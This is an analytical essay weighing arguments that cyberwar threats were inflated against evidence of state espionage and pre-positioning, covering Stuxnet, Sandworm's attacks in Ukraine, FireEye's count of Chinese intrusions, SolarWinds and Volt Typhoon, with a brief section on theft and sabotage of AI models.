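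Epstein's best argument is that whatever can happen by accident can also happen on purpose. Overgrown trees touching power lines helped start the 2003 blackout, so a capable attacker might be able to cause one like it. The blackout is good evidence that such damage is possible, but it does not show whether any attacker had the access and skill to cause it, or wanted to.

He is less convincing when he compares demanding figures before paying for protection to demanding a public count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. Brito and Watkins had asked for evidence that outsiders could review, which does not have to be a figure. It is reasonable to expect people who want the government to regulate private companies to publish better evidence than a count of probes.

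Brito and Watkins's criticism of the evidence therefore holds almost entirely. Their conclusion that the threat was inflated holds as a judgement on what some officials and authors said in public. Senator Jay Rockefeller, for example, told a hearing that attackers could shut down power, telecommunications and finance: "you just think of it, and they can do it". The public evidence came nowhere near supporting that claim. Brito and Watkins acknowledged, however, that security risks from criminals and hostile states were real and pressing.

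### Lawson on disasters and analogies

Brito and Watkins borrowed the term "cyber doom" from a 2011 paper by Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah. Lawson drew on history to argue that societies withstand disasters and infrastructure failures much better than doom scenarios assume. His later book, *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, has a chapter on exaggerated fears of panic, paralysis and social collapse.

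Clarke and Knake's scenario gets worse after the attack, as cities run out of food and people loot shops. In real blackouts, New Yorkers looted on a large scale in 1977 but stayed mostly calm in 2003. Both blackouts ended fairly quickly, so they are a poor guide to the weeks-long blackout Clarke and Knake imagined, with permanently damaged generators and melted transmission lines.

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Lawson and Michael Middleton, who studies argumentation, examined how Americans used the analogy from 1991 to 2016. They combined content analysis (systematically sorting texts by what they contain) with rhetorical analysis. They found that the phrase's meaning changed little over those 25 years, and that it referred to a catastrophe with physical effects. They also found that government officials did the most to spread the fear, often without supporting evidence or a clear account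 of who would attack, and that journalists repeated officials' claims uncritically. Brito and Watkins had earlier criticized the press in much the same way, but based on a handful of examples.

In 2016 Russian hackers interfered in the American presidential election without destroying anything. Many people then argued that the Pearl Harbor analogy had focused the country on the wrong kind of threat. In C4ISRNET's *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*, Lawson and Middleton also warn that relying on the analogy could make other threats harder to recognise. In his speech, for example, Panetta mentioned the theft of business information and national security secrets only to say that destructive attacks were a greater danger. Officials kept using the phrase, but that doesn't show they would have seen the Russian operation coming without it.

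### Can an undated prediction fail?

Gorelick's prediction that an attack would come "at some point" can never be proved wrong, because it has no deadline. Panetta said only that one could happen, which is even harder to disprove. He said it would involve physical destruction and loss of life, but others have used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" much more loosely. According to RealClearPolicy's *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (2020), some people believed that such an attack had happened twice in two months. In one case, Valeriano recounts, the lawyer Sidney Powell used the phrase for her false claim that foreign countries had rigged voting machines against Donald Trump.

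Years without a cyber Pearl Harbor can count as evidence against the prediction, even though they cannot refute it. Suppose the chance of such an attack had been 10 per cent in every year from 1991. The chance of 29 years without one would have been about 5 per cent, so anyone who believed the risk was that high should have lowered their estimate considerably by 2020. If the yearly chance was 2 per cent, the chance of 29 years without an attack was 56 per cent, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against that estimate. The calculation assumes that the risk stayed constant, although Americans depend on computers far more than they did in 1991.

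According to OODA Loop, James Lewis, who worked at the think tank behind the 2008 commission, told a security conference that he first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995. He said the world had since had more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks but no big headlines about cyberterrorism. This is decent evidence that terrorists preferred conventional attacks, but weaker evidence about states, which might save a major cyberattack for a war.

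Perhaps the predicted attack did not happen because people listened to the warnings, which would make the warnings look like false alarms even though they worked. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article made this argument about the year 2000 problem, which arose because many programs stored the year as two digits. Engineers put enormous effort into repairing the programs, and when the feared disasters did not happen, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

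Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prompted precautions that prevented the disaster. Supporting that claim requires evidence that people took the recommended precautions in time and that those who ignored the warning fared worse. Panetta's speech counts against it. After 21 years of warnings, he complained that Congress had not passed the law he wanted and that too few companies had invested in even basic security. If he was right, American infrastructure had stayed poorly defended and escaped disaster anyway. The attack may have been harder than he thought, or perhaps nobody capable of it wanted to carry it out.

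Precautions appear to have helped against smaller attacks. In July 2009 someone flooded American and South Korean government websites with requests, and several stopped working for a few hours. Clarke, who was wrong about Brazil, says the White House's servers handled the traffic easily because he had earlier arranged for "edge caching", which spreads copies of a site across many servers.

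## How often states use cyberattacks and what they achieve

Around the time of Panetta's speech, political scientists began to argue that nobody had carried out a cyber Pearl Harbor because cyberattacks are a poor way for a state to get what it wants. The Cato Institute's annotated reading list, *The Cyberskeptics*, includes many of their articles. These scholars wrote mostly about cyberattacks, so their conclusions may not apply to espionage.

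### Whether a cyberattack can be war

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid follows the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz in defining an act of war as violent, instrumental and political. "Instrumental" means that the attacker uses violence to make the enemy do something. In Rid's view, no known cyberattack has met all three conditions. The attacks that blocked Estonian websites in 2007 may have had a political purpose, for example, but flooding a website with requests isn't violent. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges for a political purpose but hurt nobody, so whether it fits the definition depends on whether breaking a machine counts as violence.

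Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place* (2013), objected that scholars had not thought carefully enough about how force, violence and killing relate to one another. Rid replied in *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) that computer code cannot harm a human body directly, so an attacker who wants to hurt people first has to turn a computer-controlled machine into a weapon. That is true, but most people would call cutting a car's brake lines violence, even though it also relies on a machine to do the harm.

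An attack can also matter without any violence. A reviewer of Rid's work, writing on the defence website War on the Rocks, gives the example of a virus that disables the catapults on a 15-billion-dollar aircraft carrier, making the carrier useless without destroying any aircraft. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, writes in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that "cyberwar does not need to be war to make war obsolete," and worries that the argument over definitions could therefore become purely academic.

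Rid's definition is useful for answering people who call every website outage a war, but it doesn't establish how much damage a state could do with a cyberattack or how likely a state is to launch one.

### Why temporary damage seldom wins concessions

Gartzke argues that states need a reason to attack as well as the ability. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but hardly any do, because it would serve no purpose. In his account, states use force either to take something, such as territory, or to make another government do what it otherwise would not. Hackers cannot occupy territory, so on their own they can only try to coerce.

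Coercion works when the target expects serious and lasting harm if it refuses. Gartzke thinks engineers would repair most of the damage from a cyberattack quickly and fairly cheaply, even if it shut down power grids or airports. The losses in the meantime could be enormous, but a government can't recover them by giving in, so they shouldn't much affect what it does next.

The attacker could threaten to strike again, but it would have to show that it can. Suppose a foreign power claims that it can switch off America's mobile phone networks at will. The American government may suspect a bluff. If the foreign power proves its claim, it also helps the Americans find and fix the weakness. Gartzke therefore calls such capabilities "use and lose". He contrasts them with stealth aircraft, whose existence the United States could reveal without losing much of their military value, because other countries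 were slow to develop countermeasures.

Anonymity also makes it harder to coerce a state with cyberattacks. It protects attackers from retaliation, which is useful for spying, but a state that wants concessions has to identify itself. Otherwise the target can't tell whether a demand comes from the real attacker, and doesn't know whom to concede to.

Gartzke uses Pearl Harbor to argue that cyberattacks are useful mainly in support of conventional force, and therefore mainly to states that are already strong. Japan attacked to weaken the American fleet for long enough to seize oil in Southeast Asia and fortify what it had taken. If Japan's bombs could only have disabled ships for hours, days or possibly weeks, Gartzke argues, it would almost certainly have preferred not to start the war, because the attack would have done little to delay the American response.

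In this example, the value of the disruption depends on how long it lasts compared with how long the attacker needs. Japan needed many months, but a state that could take what it wanted in two weeks might need only two weeks of disruption. Gartzke accepts that temporary damage can help an invasion, but he says that cyberattacks are at most a nuisance to powerful states that are safe from conventional attack. That doesn't follow, because an enemy could benefit from delaying American forces on their way to a war overseas without planning to invade the United States. American officials later feared this kind of delay from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group.

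The "use and lose" argument also has a gap, because a hacker with access to fifty separate networks could disrupt one to prove that access and keep the other forty-nine in reserve. The argument is strongest when all the targets share one flaw, because a single repair then protects them all.

Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, argues that the main danger of cyberattacks is that they widen the range of harm states can do to one another without going to war. He thinks that analysing them as a form of war misses this. In their exchange *A Cyber Disagreement*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay accused Kello of technological determinism, the belief that a new technology largely dictates how people will behave. Even so, Kello's point exposes a limit of Gartzke's argument, which mostly concerns coercion, because a saboteur can succeed without making any demands.

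### What Stuxnet required

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argued that Stuxnet showed how cyberattacks can slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many people had taken it as proof that weak states, or even individuals, could now do serious damage to strong ones. But building the weapon was so complicated that attacking looked harder, and defending more feasible, than most people had assumed. Lindsay also thought that states find cyberattacks most attractive while deterrence is working, because a government that is afraid to bomb a factory may be willing to hack it instead.

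Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop, which supports Lindsay's view of the difficulty. Stuxnet then spread far beyond the enrichment plant at Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it. The damage may not have been worth the effort. According to the Cato Institute's summary, Ivanka Barzashka concluded in a 2013 article that Stuxnet had done no lasting harm to Iran's enrichment programme.

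But Stuxnet is a single operation, and an unusually demanding one, because the attackers had to sabotage specialised machines without the operators noticing. Erasing the data on a company's computers is much easier. Attacks can also require less skill over time, as people reuse old code or automate more of the work. Lindsay's study is therefore good evidence that precise physical sabotage was very hard around 2010, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack or later years.

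Aanonsen (2025) argues in *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* that this exceptional case still shapes how people imagine the role of cyber operations in international conflict. That is a problem for both sceptics and alarmists, who have treated Stuxnet as typical when it suited them. According to *Stuxnet revisited*, the Hertie School's notice for a later talk, Lindsay has returned to the case to stress how hard it is to study operations designed to stay hidden.

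### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains more generally why cyberattacks achieve less than expected. He compares hackers to the undercover agents who infiltrated political groups and factories during the Cold War. Hackers have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it without anyone noticing, gain control, and keep that control until the attack has worked. If the victim discovers them too early, they usually fail.

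He argues that attackers want speed, intensity and control but can maximise at most two of the three, which he calls a trilemma. Speed is how quickly an attacker can produce an effect after starting work. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's power over the hacked system and over what happens as a result. A hacker who hurries has less time to study the system and makes more mistakes. Breaking into more computers raises the chance that a victim will notice. Gaining more control takes longer preparation and often means choosing fewer targets.

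Maschmeyer tested the idea on five cyberattacks in Ukraine. Investigators attribute four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group they link to Russian military intelligence.

| Target or name | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted some systems | Defenders reversed the damage within 20 hours, and the attack did not influence the election |
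| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Disrupted the grid | Early discovery; disruption over within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Only part of the intended disruption | Early discovery; disruption over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to organisations in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets | Did not spread by itself; damage reversible |

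NotPetya was the most damaging of the five. The hackers broke into the Ukrainian company that makes M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program. At least one of the company's servers had not been updated since 2013. The hackers hid their program in an official software update, so customers installed it themselves. It then copied itself across each customer's network and permanently destroyed data. It also demanded a ransom, but this was a deception, because no key for recovering the data existed.

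Maschmeyer gives an estimate that NotPetya reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5 per cent. But NotPetya also hit Russian organisations, including the state oil company Rosneft, and the United States responded with sanctions and later charged six Russian officers. Security researchers found signs that the hackers had underestimated how far it would spread. For BadRabbit, the hackers reused much of the same code but made the encryption reversible and stopped the program from spreading by itself. BadRabbit took them twice as long as NotPetya and achieved very little.

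These two attacks fit the trade-off well, though Maschmeyer's evidence is uneven. The figure of 500,000 computers comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. BadRabbit is also an odd example of a well-controlled attack, since 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia. With only five attacks, differences in luck or in the targets' defences could explain part of the pattern. To his credit, Maschmeyer says that an attack scoring highly on speed, intensity and control at once would count against his argument, and none of the five scores highly on all three.

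He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured cyberattacks. Russia was a leading cyber power facing a much weaker neighbour, its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian factories used Russian technology. If cyberattacks achieved little there, he reasons, they should achieve even less elsewhere. During the same conflict, Russia took Crimea with local proxies and unmarked soldiers, and he found no sign that hackers had contributed.

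Maschmeyer's standard for success is high, however. He judges the attacks by whether they helped Russia turn Ukraine away from the European Union or shifted the balance of power, and few single operations of any kind would meet that standard. He may also be judging them against the wrong aim, since Russia has never stated one. Some analysts think Russia was sending a signal, and others think it was testing its tools. Maschmeyer answers that nobody can agree on who the signal was for or what it meant. He also finds it very unlikely that anyone would spend years preparing an attack merely as a test, since using it allows future victims to fix the weakness.

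Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the conclusion that cyber operations have limited use left out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that every operation that depends on secret exploitation faces the same trade-off. He added that cyberattacks tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. This is only a tendency, so a patient attacker with no deadline could still do serious damage, and Maschmeyer allows for rare cases of hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky.

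### Counting attacks between rivals

Case studies can't show how often states attack one another, so the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected data on cyber incidents between rival states. According to the Cato Institute's summary, their book *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015) found that states usually act in a limited, low-intensity way, mostly against existing regional rivals, and that the incidents have no long-term effects. They concluded that people had inflated the threat of cyberwar. In a 2019 paper, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen again found few aggressive attacks aimed at a dramatic or decisive result.

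This count is better evidence than a few frightening stories because the researchers looked for routine incidents as well as famous ones. But they could only include incidents that someone had discovered and made public, and much of what the public learns depends on what security companies choose to publish.

The missing incidents could bias the results in either direction. Suppose researchers record 100 incidents, of which 5 caused severe damage. If the public hears about every severe incident but only a tenth of the minor ones, the true total is 955, and the severe share falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding, the records will make states look less capable than they are.

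A long blackout is hard to hide, though people may mistake its cause, as Clarke and Knake did with Brazil. But when hackers break into a power company and wait, the public sees nothing. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that states rarely caused severe damage, but poor evidence of how many states had the access to cause it.

States may also have chosen to limit their cyberattacks. Valeriano and Jensen seem to think so, since they warn that a more aggressive American policy could weaken the norms that encourage restraint. If states have been following a norm, they could stop. Lindsay's claim that cyberattacks appeal most while deterrence is working also suggests that states would behave differently if deterrence failed. Peacetime data therefore can't establish how they would act in a major war.

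### Cyberattacks and the fighting in Ukraine

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in the earlier, smaller war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. If hackers had been helping the soldiers or reacting to them, changes in the cyberattacks should have tended to follow changes in the fighting, or the reverse. Kostyuk and Zhukov found little or no such connection. Maschmeyer cites their article as evidence that hackers made no difference to the military action.

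Comparing the timing of cyberattacks and fighting is a good way to find out whether frequent, small attacks affect daily fighting, but it could easily miss the effect of one large attack that hackers had spent a year preparing for a particular morning.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The network belonged to the American company Viasat, which said the attack had affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Months earlier, Maschmeyer had written that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine after BadRabbit and gone back to espionage. That was a reasonable description of the previous few years, but it did not predict what Russia would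 do in a larger war.

The Viasat attack fits Gartzke's theory better than the idea of a cyber Pearl Harbor, because a strong state used it alongside an invasion of a weaker neighbour. It also fits part of Maschmeyer's theory, since much of the damage fell on customers outside Ukraine. But its timing shows that hackers can support an army when their own side chooses the date of the invasion.

The attack on the satellite network could have helped Russia's invasion even though Russia failed to capture Kyiv. Gartzke compares cyberattacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which could clear a trench but couldn't break through without infantry. A barrage can succeed even if the infantry then fails. The attack's usefulness depends on how much the loss of the network hampered Ukraine's forces in the first hours, and Ukrainian officials have given differing accounts of that.

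In December 2023, hackers attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, and about 24 million customers lost service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May, seven months earlier. Maschmeyer would expect such an intense attack to need that much preparation, and Gartzke would expect the company to restore its network, as it did. Ukraine kept fighting, so by Maschmeyer's standard the attack probably achieved little. That standard leaves out most of the harm to people who lost phone service during a war.

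## Why doubts about cyberwar do not carry over to espionage

The main reasons for doubting cyberwar explain why disruption seldom gets a state what it wants, and they don't carry over to espionage because a spy doesn't need to disrupt anything. If officials spent two decades exaggerating the danger of cyberattacks, their warnings about digital theft may also seem exaggerated, since many of the same officials and companies give both warnings and often describe theft in the language of attack. In September 2015, President Obama called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

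### Applying the sceptics' reasons to a spy

Gartzke doubts claims about cyberwar mainly because engineers soon repair the damage from a cyberattack. A power company, for example, can restart its generators. This reasoning doesn't apply to espionage, because a company can't undo the copying of a file. The company also keeps the original, so nothing stops working and it may never notice the theft. The thief can use the copy for as long as the information stays useful.

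A spy also makes no demands, so he doesn't need to reveal who he is or what he can do. Gartzke notes that espionage works best when nobody knows who did it, or that it happened at all.

Timing and escalation also matter less to a spy. The attack on Viasat's modems could help the Russian army only if it worked around the hour of the invasion, but a spy can usually copy a design on any of several hundred days. A spy has less reason to fear that the operation will spread out of control, as NotPetya did, or provoke retaliation. Spying has its own risks, and Gartzke points out that catching a foreign agent could once give a country grounds for war. The internet reduces the personal danger by letting spies work from home, though they may leave traces that investigators can find.

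Maschmeyer's trilemma partly applies to espionage, because a spy also has to break in, stay hidden and control the machine that holds the files. But a spy can work slowly and doesn't need severe effects on many targets. The trilemma would mainly constrain a thief who is in a hurry or trying to take a lot from a closely watched network.

Leading sceptics accepted that espionage was common or important. Gartzke called it "by far the most compelling scenario" for how the internet might transform political conflict. Thomas Rid thought sabotage might in principle qualify as war but espionage could not, according to IEEE's review of his book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Rid could therefore be right about cyberwar even if spies were copying files from every large company in America. The Cato Institute says the writers on its sceptical reading list generally support sensible protection against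 theft and espionage.

Some of the older warnings, including the 2008 commission's, started from real espionage. Rejecting the commission's conclusion that America was losing a battle in cyberspace is no reason to doubt that the spying happened.

An official who exaggerated the risk of blackouts deserves less trust when he makes an unsupported claim about theft. But his record matters only for claims that depend on his word, and the evidence of Chinese commercial espionage includes much more than officials' warnings.

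### The agreement between Obama and Xi

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report that blamed Unit 61398 of the Chinese army for years of theft from companies. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. That August it charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of technology related to American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter. He pleaded guilty in 2016, which is much stronger evidence of espionage than a warning in a speech.

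On 25 September 2015, with Xi Jinping in Washington, Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The commitment covered only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, so both governments could still steal military and political secrets without breaking it. The word "knowingly" also left room for a government to say it was unaware of what hackers in its country were doing.

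### FireEye's count

*Redline Drawn*, published by FireEye in June 2016, is the best-known attempt to measure what had changed. It covers about three and a half years from early 2013, in which the company identified 262 network compromises by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or supporting Chinese interests. FireEye counted any successful remote entry into a victim's network as a compromise. Of the 262, 182 were on the networks of American organisations and the remaining 80 affected 25 other countries.

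FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of over 90 per cent. The April 2014 figure is more than a quarter of the total for the whole period, which would be odd if it counted only new break-ins. FireEye's graph shows "active" compromises, so it probably counts a long break-in once for each month it lasted.

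FCW also compares 13 groups active after the agreement with the 60 to 70 that FireEye tracked in 2013, which makes the fall look larger than it was. The 13 were only the groups that had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, while the earlier figure seems to cover every Chinese group FireEye was following.

The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) makes a more serious mistake by saying that the 182 American compromises affected "critical information infrastructure". FireEye had written only that they were on the networks of American entities, and many of its examples were ordinary companies. Readers could easily have taken a count of break-ins, most of them probably for spying, as evidence that China was preparing to attack essential services.

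A security company sees only part of what happens. FireEye drew on investigations for its clients and on data from its monitoring services and products, and it acknowledged that its view of each region depended on who its customers were. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weedon, 2015), given by a FireEye manager, puts the number of customers at 3,100 in 67 countries, which is a large but non-random sample.

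Late discovery also makes recent months look quieter than they were. Suppose 20 break-ins are under way every month, and investigators find a quarter of them within three months and the rest within two years. A graph drawn today would show about five for the latest month and 20 for the same month two years ago. This could explain some of the fall in early 2016, but it is a poor explanation for a decline that began in mid-2014.

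The count also couldn't show whether China was keeping its promise, because it included spying that the agreement allowed. FireEye could often infer a motive from what the hackers took, but some information, such as navigation technology, is useful to both armies and companies. But FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to invent a fall in hacking, which makes its main finding more believable.

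### Why the numbers fell

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who said China appeared to be keeping its pledge. But the decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

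FireEye gave three main causes. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Public reports had exposed Chinese operations. And the American government had begun to punish China for them, first with the indictments and then with the threat of sanctions. FireEye's figures started falling within months of the May 2014 indictment, which fits the third explanation well. But Xi's reforms were under way in the same period, so it is unclear from the timing how much each contributed. FireEye also had an interest in crediting public reports, because one of them was its own.

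Some hackers may have moved to other targets. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that since late 2015 there had been a burst of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group appeared to have left the American energy sector for Russia and other former Soviet republics. FireEye listed no compromises in Russia, so a group that moved there might have seemed to disappear. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike said that the hackers "were just hacking Chinese companies", according to Cyware, relaying a report in the Register.

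Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raises the possibility that others may have become harder to catch. FireEye found that one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. But it saw no coordinated change across the groups, so better hiding probably explains only part of the fall.

The agreement may still have helped keep the numbers low after they had fallen. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that it had had "a marked impact" on Chinese behaviour. Both his view and the view that it achieved nothing are hard to test, because nobody can observe what China would have done without it.

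### Whether the theft resumed

Joyce also thought that China was by then breaking the agreement. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him saying that the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of it and that their behaviour had worsened over the past year. Yet he told the same conference that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US*. These statements are compatible because a single government-supported theft for a commercial purpose would break the agreement, even if there were far fewer intrusions than in 2014.

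In a report that spring, the Office of the US Trade Representative had already accused China of violating the agreement. Mitchell (2018) explains in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that the report helped prepare the way for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office was making a case for action. The State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment.

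In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of the Chinese security company Boyusec with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which develops satellite navigation equipment, for commercial advantage and private gain. The date of the charges doesn't establish when the hacking happened, and an allegation of private gain doesn't show that the employees were working for the state. The Council on Foreign Relations, which describes the case, adds that CrowdStrike, FireEye, PwC, Symantec and other companies had recently reported new Chinese operations against American firms.

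FireEye's place on that list is important because it had announced the earlier fall, and a company that reports decreases in a threat as well as increases is more believable than one that reports only increases. Together with the official statements, these reports make it likely that Chinese hackers were stealing American business secrets in 2017 and 2018. They are weaker evidence of how much of the theft the government directed, and they don't show that theft had returned to its earlier level.

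### Claims about AI

The same distinction applies to claims about AI. Breaking into a company's network to copy model weights or algorithmic secrets is espionage, so the sceptics' arguments about coercion and temporary damage give no reason to doubt claims about it. Those arguments are relevant to attacks, such as shutting down a data centre, erasing a company's models or secretly spoiling a training run.

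Someone might warn that foreign hackers will copy an American company's newest model and then wipe its servers. The hackers' government could use the copy for as long as the model remained valuable. Wiping the servers might do little lasting harm if the company had backups, and it would reveal the break-in and invite retaliation. A reader could reasonably find the theft much more plausible than the wiping.

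Sabotage is still possible. A government trying to delay a rival's AI project would not need to make demands, and a delay of even a few months might help it a great deal. But it would have to judge the delay worth the risk, and precise sabotage of an unfamiliar system can be very difficult, as Lindsay argued about Stuxnet.

The access that lets a hacker copy a model might also let him damage it. If an AI company discovered a break-in, investigators would therefore have to look at what the intruders did to tell whether they had come to steal or to sabotage.

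### Intrusions, losses and benefits

One kind of scepticism about cyberwar does apply to espionage. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, Gartzke says the real issue is whether attackers can turn virtual harm into a tangible benefit. In his article, he raises much the same question about spies, who may collect so much material that the important facts get lost in it. Their government may also alert the victim by acting on what they find.

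Lindsay accepted that the theft was real but doubted that it helped China much. In the HuffPost article *Inflated Cybersecurity Threat Escalates US-China Mistrust*, he wrote that there was strong evidence of aggressive Chinese espionage, but that China struggled to gain an advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally. His article *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015) calls American fears of losing competitive advantage exaggerated. Even if he was right that China could do little with most stolen documents, the same might not be true of a stolen AI model.

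The number of intrusions is a poor guide to the size of the loss. FireEye described ten cases from the period around and after the agreement, one of them covering four semiconductor firms. In several, the hackers stole passwords or installed backdoors, and in three they gathered or packaged files, apparently to take them out. But FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of the ten. Some may have left unseen, though treating every compromise as a successful theft goes beyond what FireEye claimed.

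A low count of break-ins can also lead people to underestimate the harm from espionage. FireEye concluded in 2016 that Chinese hacking had become less frequent but more focused. One break-in that yields the weights of a frontier model could harm American companies more than a hundred that yield only old emails.

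## State operations that sceptics underestimated

Most sceptics of cyberwar accepted that espionage was common, but they could still underestimate what spies would achieve. Three operations that became public between 2020 and 2024 lasted longer, or reached further into government and essential services, than most outsiders had expected. In the SolarWinds operation, suspected Russian hackers used a software update to get into American government departments. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two groups that the American government links to China, got into utilities, transport and telephone companies.

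### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their computer networks. SecurityWeek reports that hackers sent out altered Orion updates between March and June 2020, with hidden code that could let them into a customer's network. According to Krebs on Security (2020), about 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an altered version.

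Stubbs and Satter wrote for Reuters that the hackers spied unnoticed for almost nine months. In December the security company FireEye, which had published the 2016 count of Chinese break-ins, announced that hackers had got into its own network. SolarWinds disclosed the altered updates five days later. FireEye's business is detecting hackers, so ordinary customers probably had little chance of noticing the intrusion.

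Installing the update gave the hackers a way in, but they rarely used it. Early reports said they had broken into more than 250 organisations, while the American government later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* describes how SolarWinds lowered its estimate after studying new evidence, including records of the internet addresses that infected systems had looked up. The claim that the hackers spied on 18,000 organisations is therefore exaggerated by a factor of well over 100. But the real victims included the Treasury and Commerce departments, so the low count is not very reassuring.

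Russia denied any connection. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research database, attributes the operation to a hacking group integrated into the Russian state. The hackers ignored more than 99 per cent of their possible victims. This selectivity is more typical of an intelligence service than of a criminal gang, though it doesn't identify the country.

The hackers' restraint fits Maschmeyer's view that breaking into more computers raises the risk of discovery. But his theory would not have led anyone to expect that a single compromised supplier could give a patient spy so many targets to choose from.

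### Volt Typhoon

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in order to be able to disrupt it later. The main public example is Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the same database, says that the group entered organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases, from mid-2021. Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published an advisory at the same time.

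In February 2024 the agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure for five years, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Most of the affected organisations were in communications, energy, transport, and water and sewage. Five years of access would put the first break-ins no later than early 2019, more than two years before Microsoft's starting date. Microsoft's report was alarming when it came out, but it understated how long the hackers had been there. The hackers were hard to spot because they used legitimate tools already in the networks, so their activity looked like an administrator's ordinary work.

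The dispute is about what the hackers wanted. Microsoft concluded with only medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. The 2024 advisory described a broader aim. According to the text reproduced in AHA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a notice to American hospitals, the hackers were seeking to prepare "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" on infrastructure in the event of a major crisis or conflict.

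In a briefing on intrusions during 2025, Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said that a group "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon had got inside the control systems of American utilities, according to a press report republished by SoylentNews. He said the group took nothing useful as intellectual property, and that what it learned was useful only for disruption or destruction. If he is right, commercial theft is a poor explanation for the intrusions. But Dragos sells protection for such systems, and learning how to shut down a utility doesn't show that China has decided to do it.

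*A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that officials say the same targets are also good for gathering intelligence. This is easy to believe about a defence contractor or a telephone company. A water utility holds far fewer secrets, so hackers who stay inside one for years are more likely to be preparing for disruption.

Exposure did not stop Volt Typhoon. In December 2023 the FBI obtained a court order and took over the main server behind a network of hacked routers that the group used to hide its activity. The group attacked 3,045 other devices to try to rebuild the network, but captured only 630. But Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the hackers had begun building a second hidden network before they lost the first.

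In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described this second network, which they call Silent Train. The hackers had used it for about three years. They also exploited several zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, and in several cases they erased or altered records of their activity.

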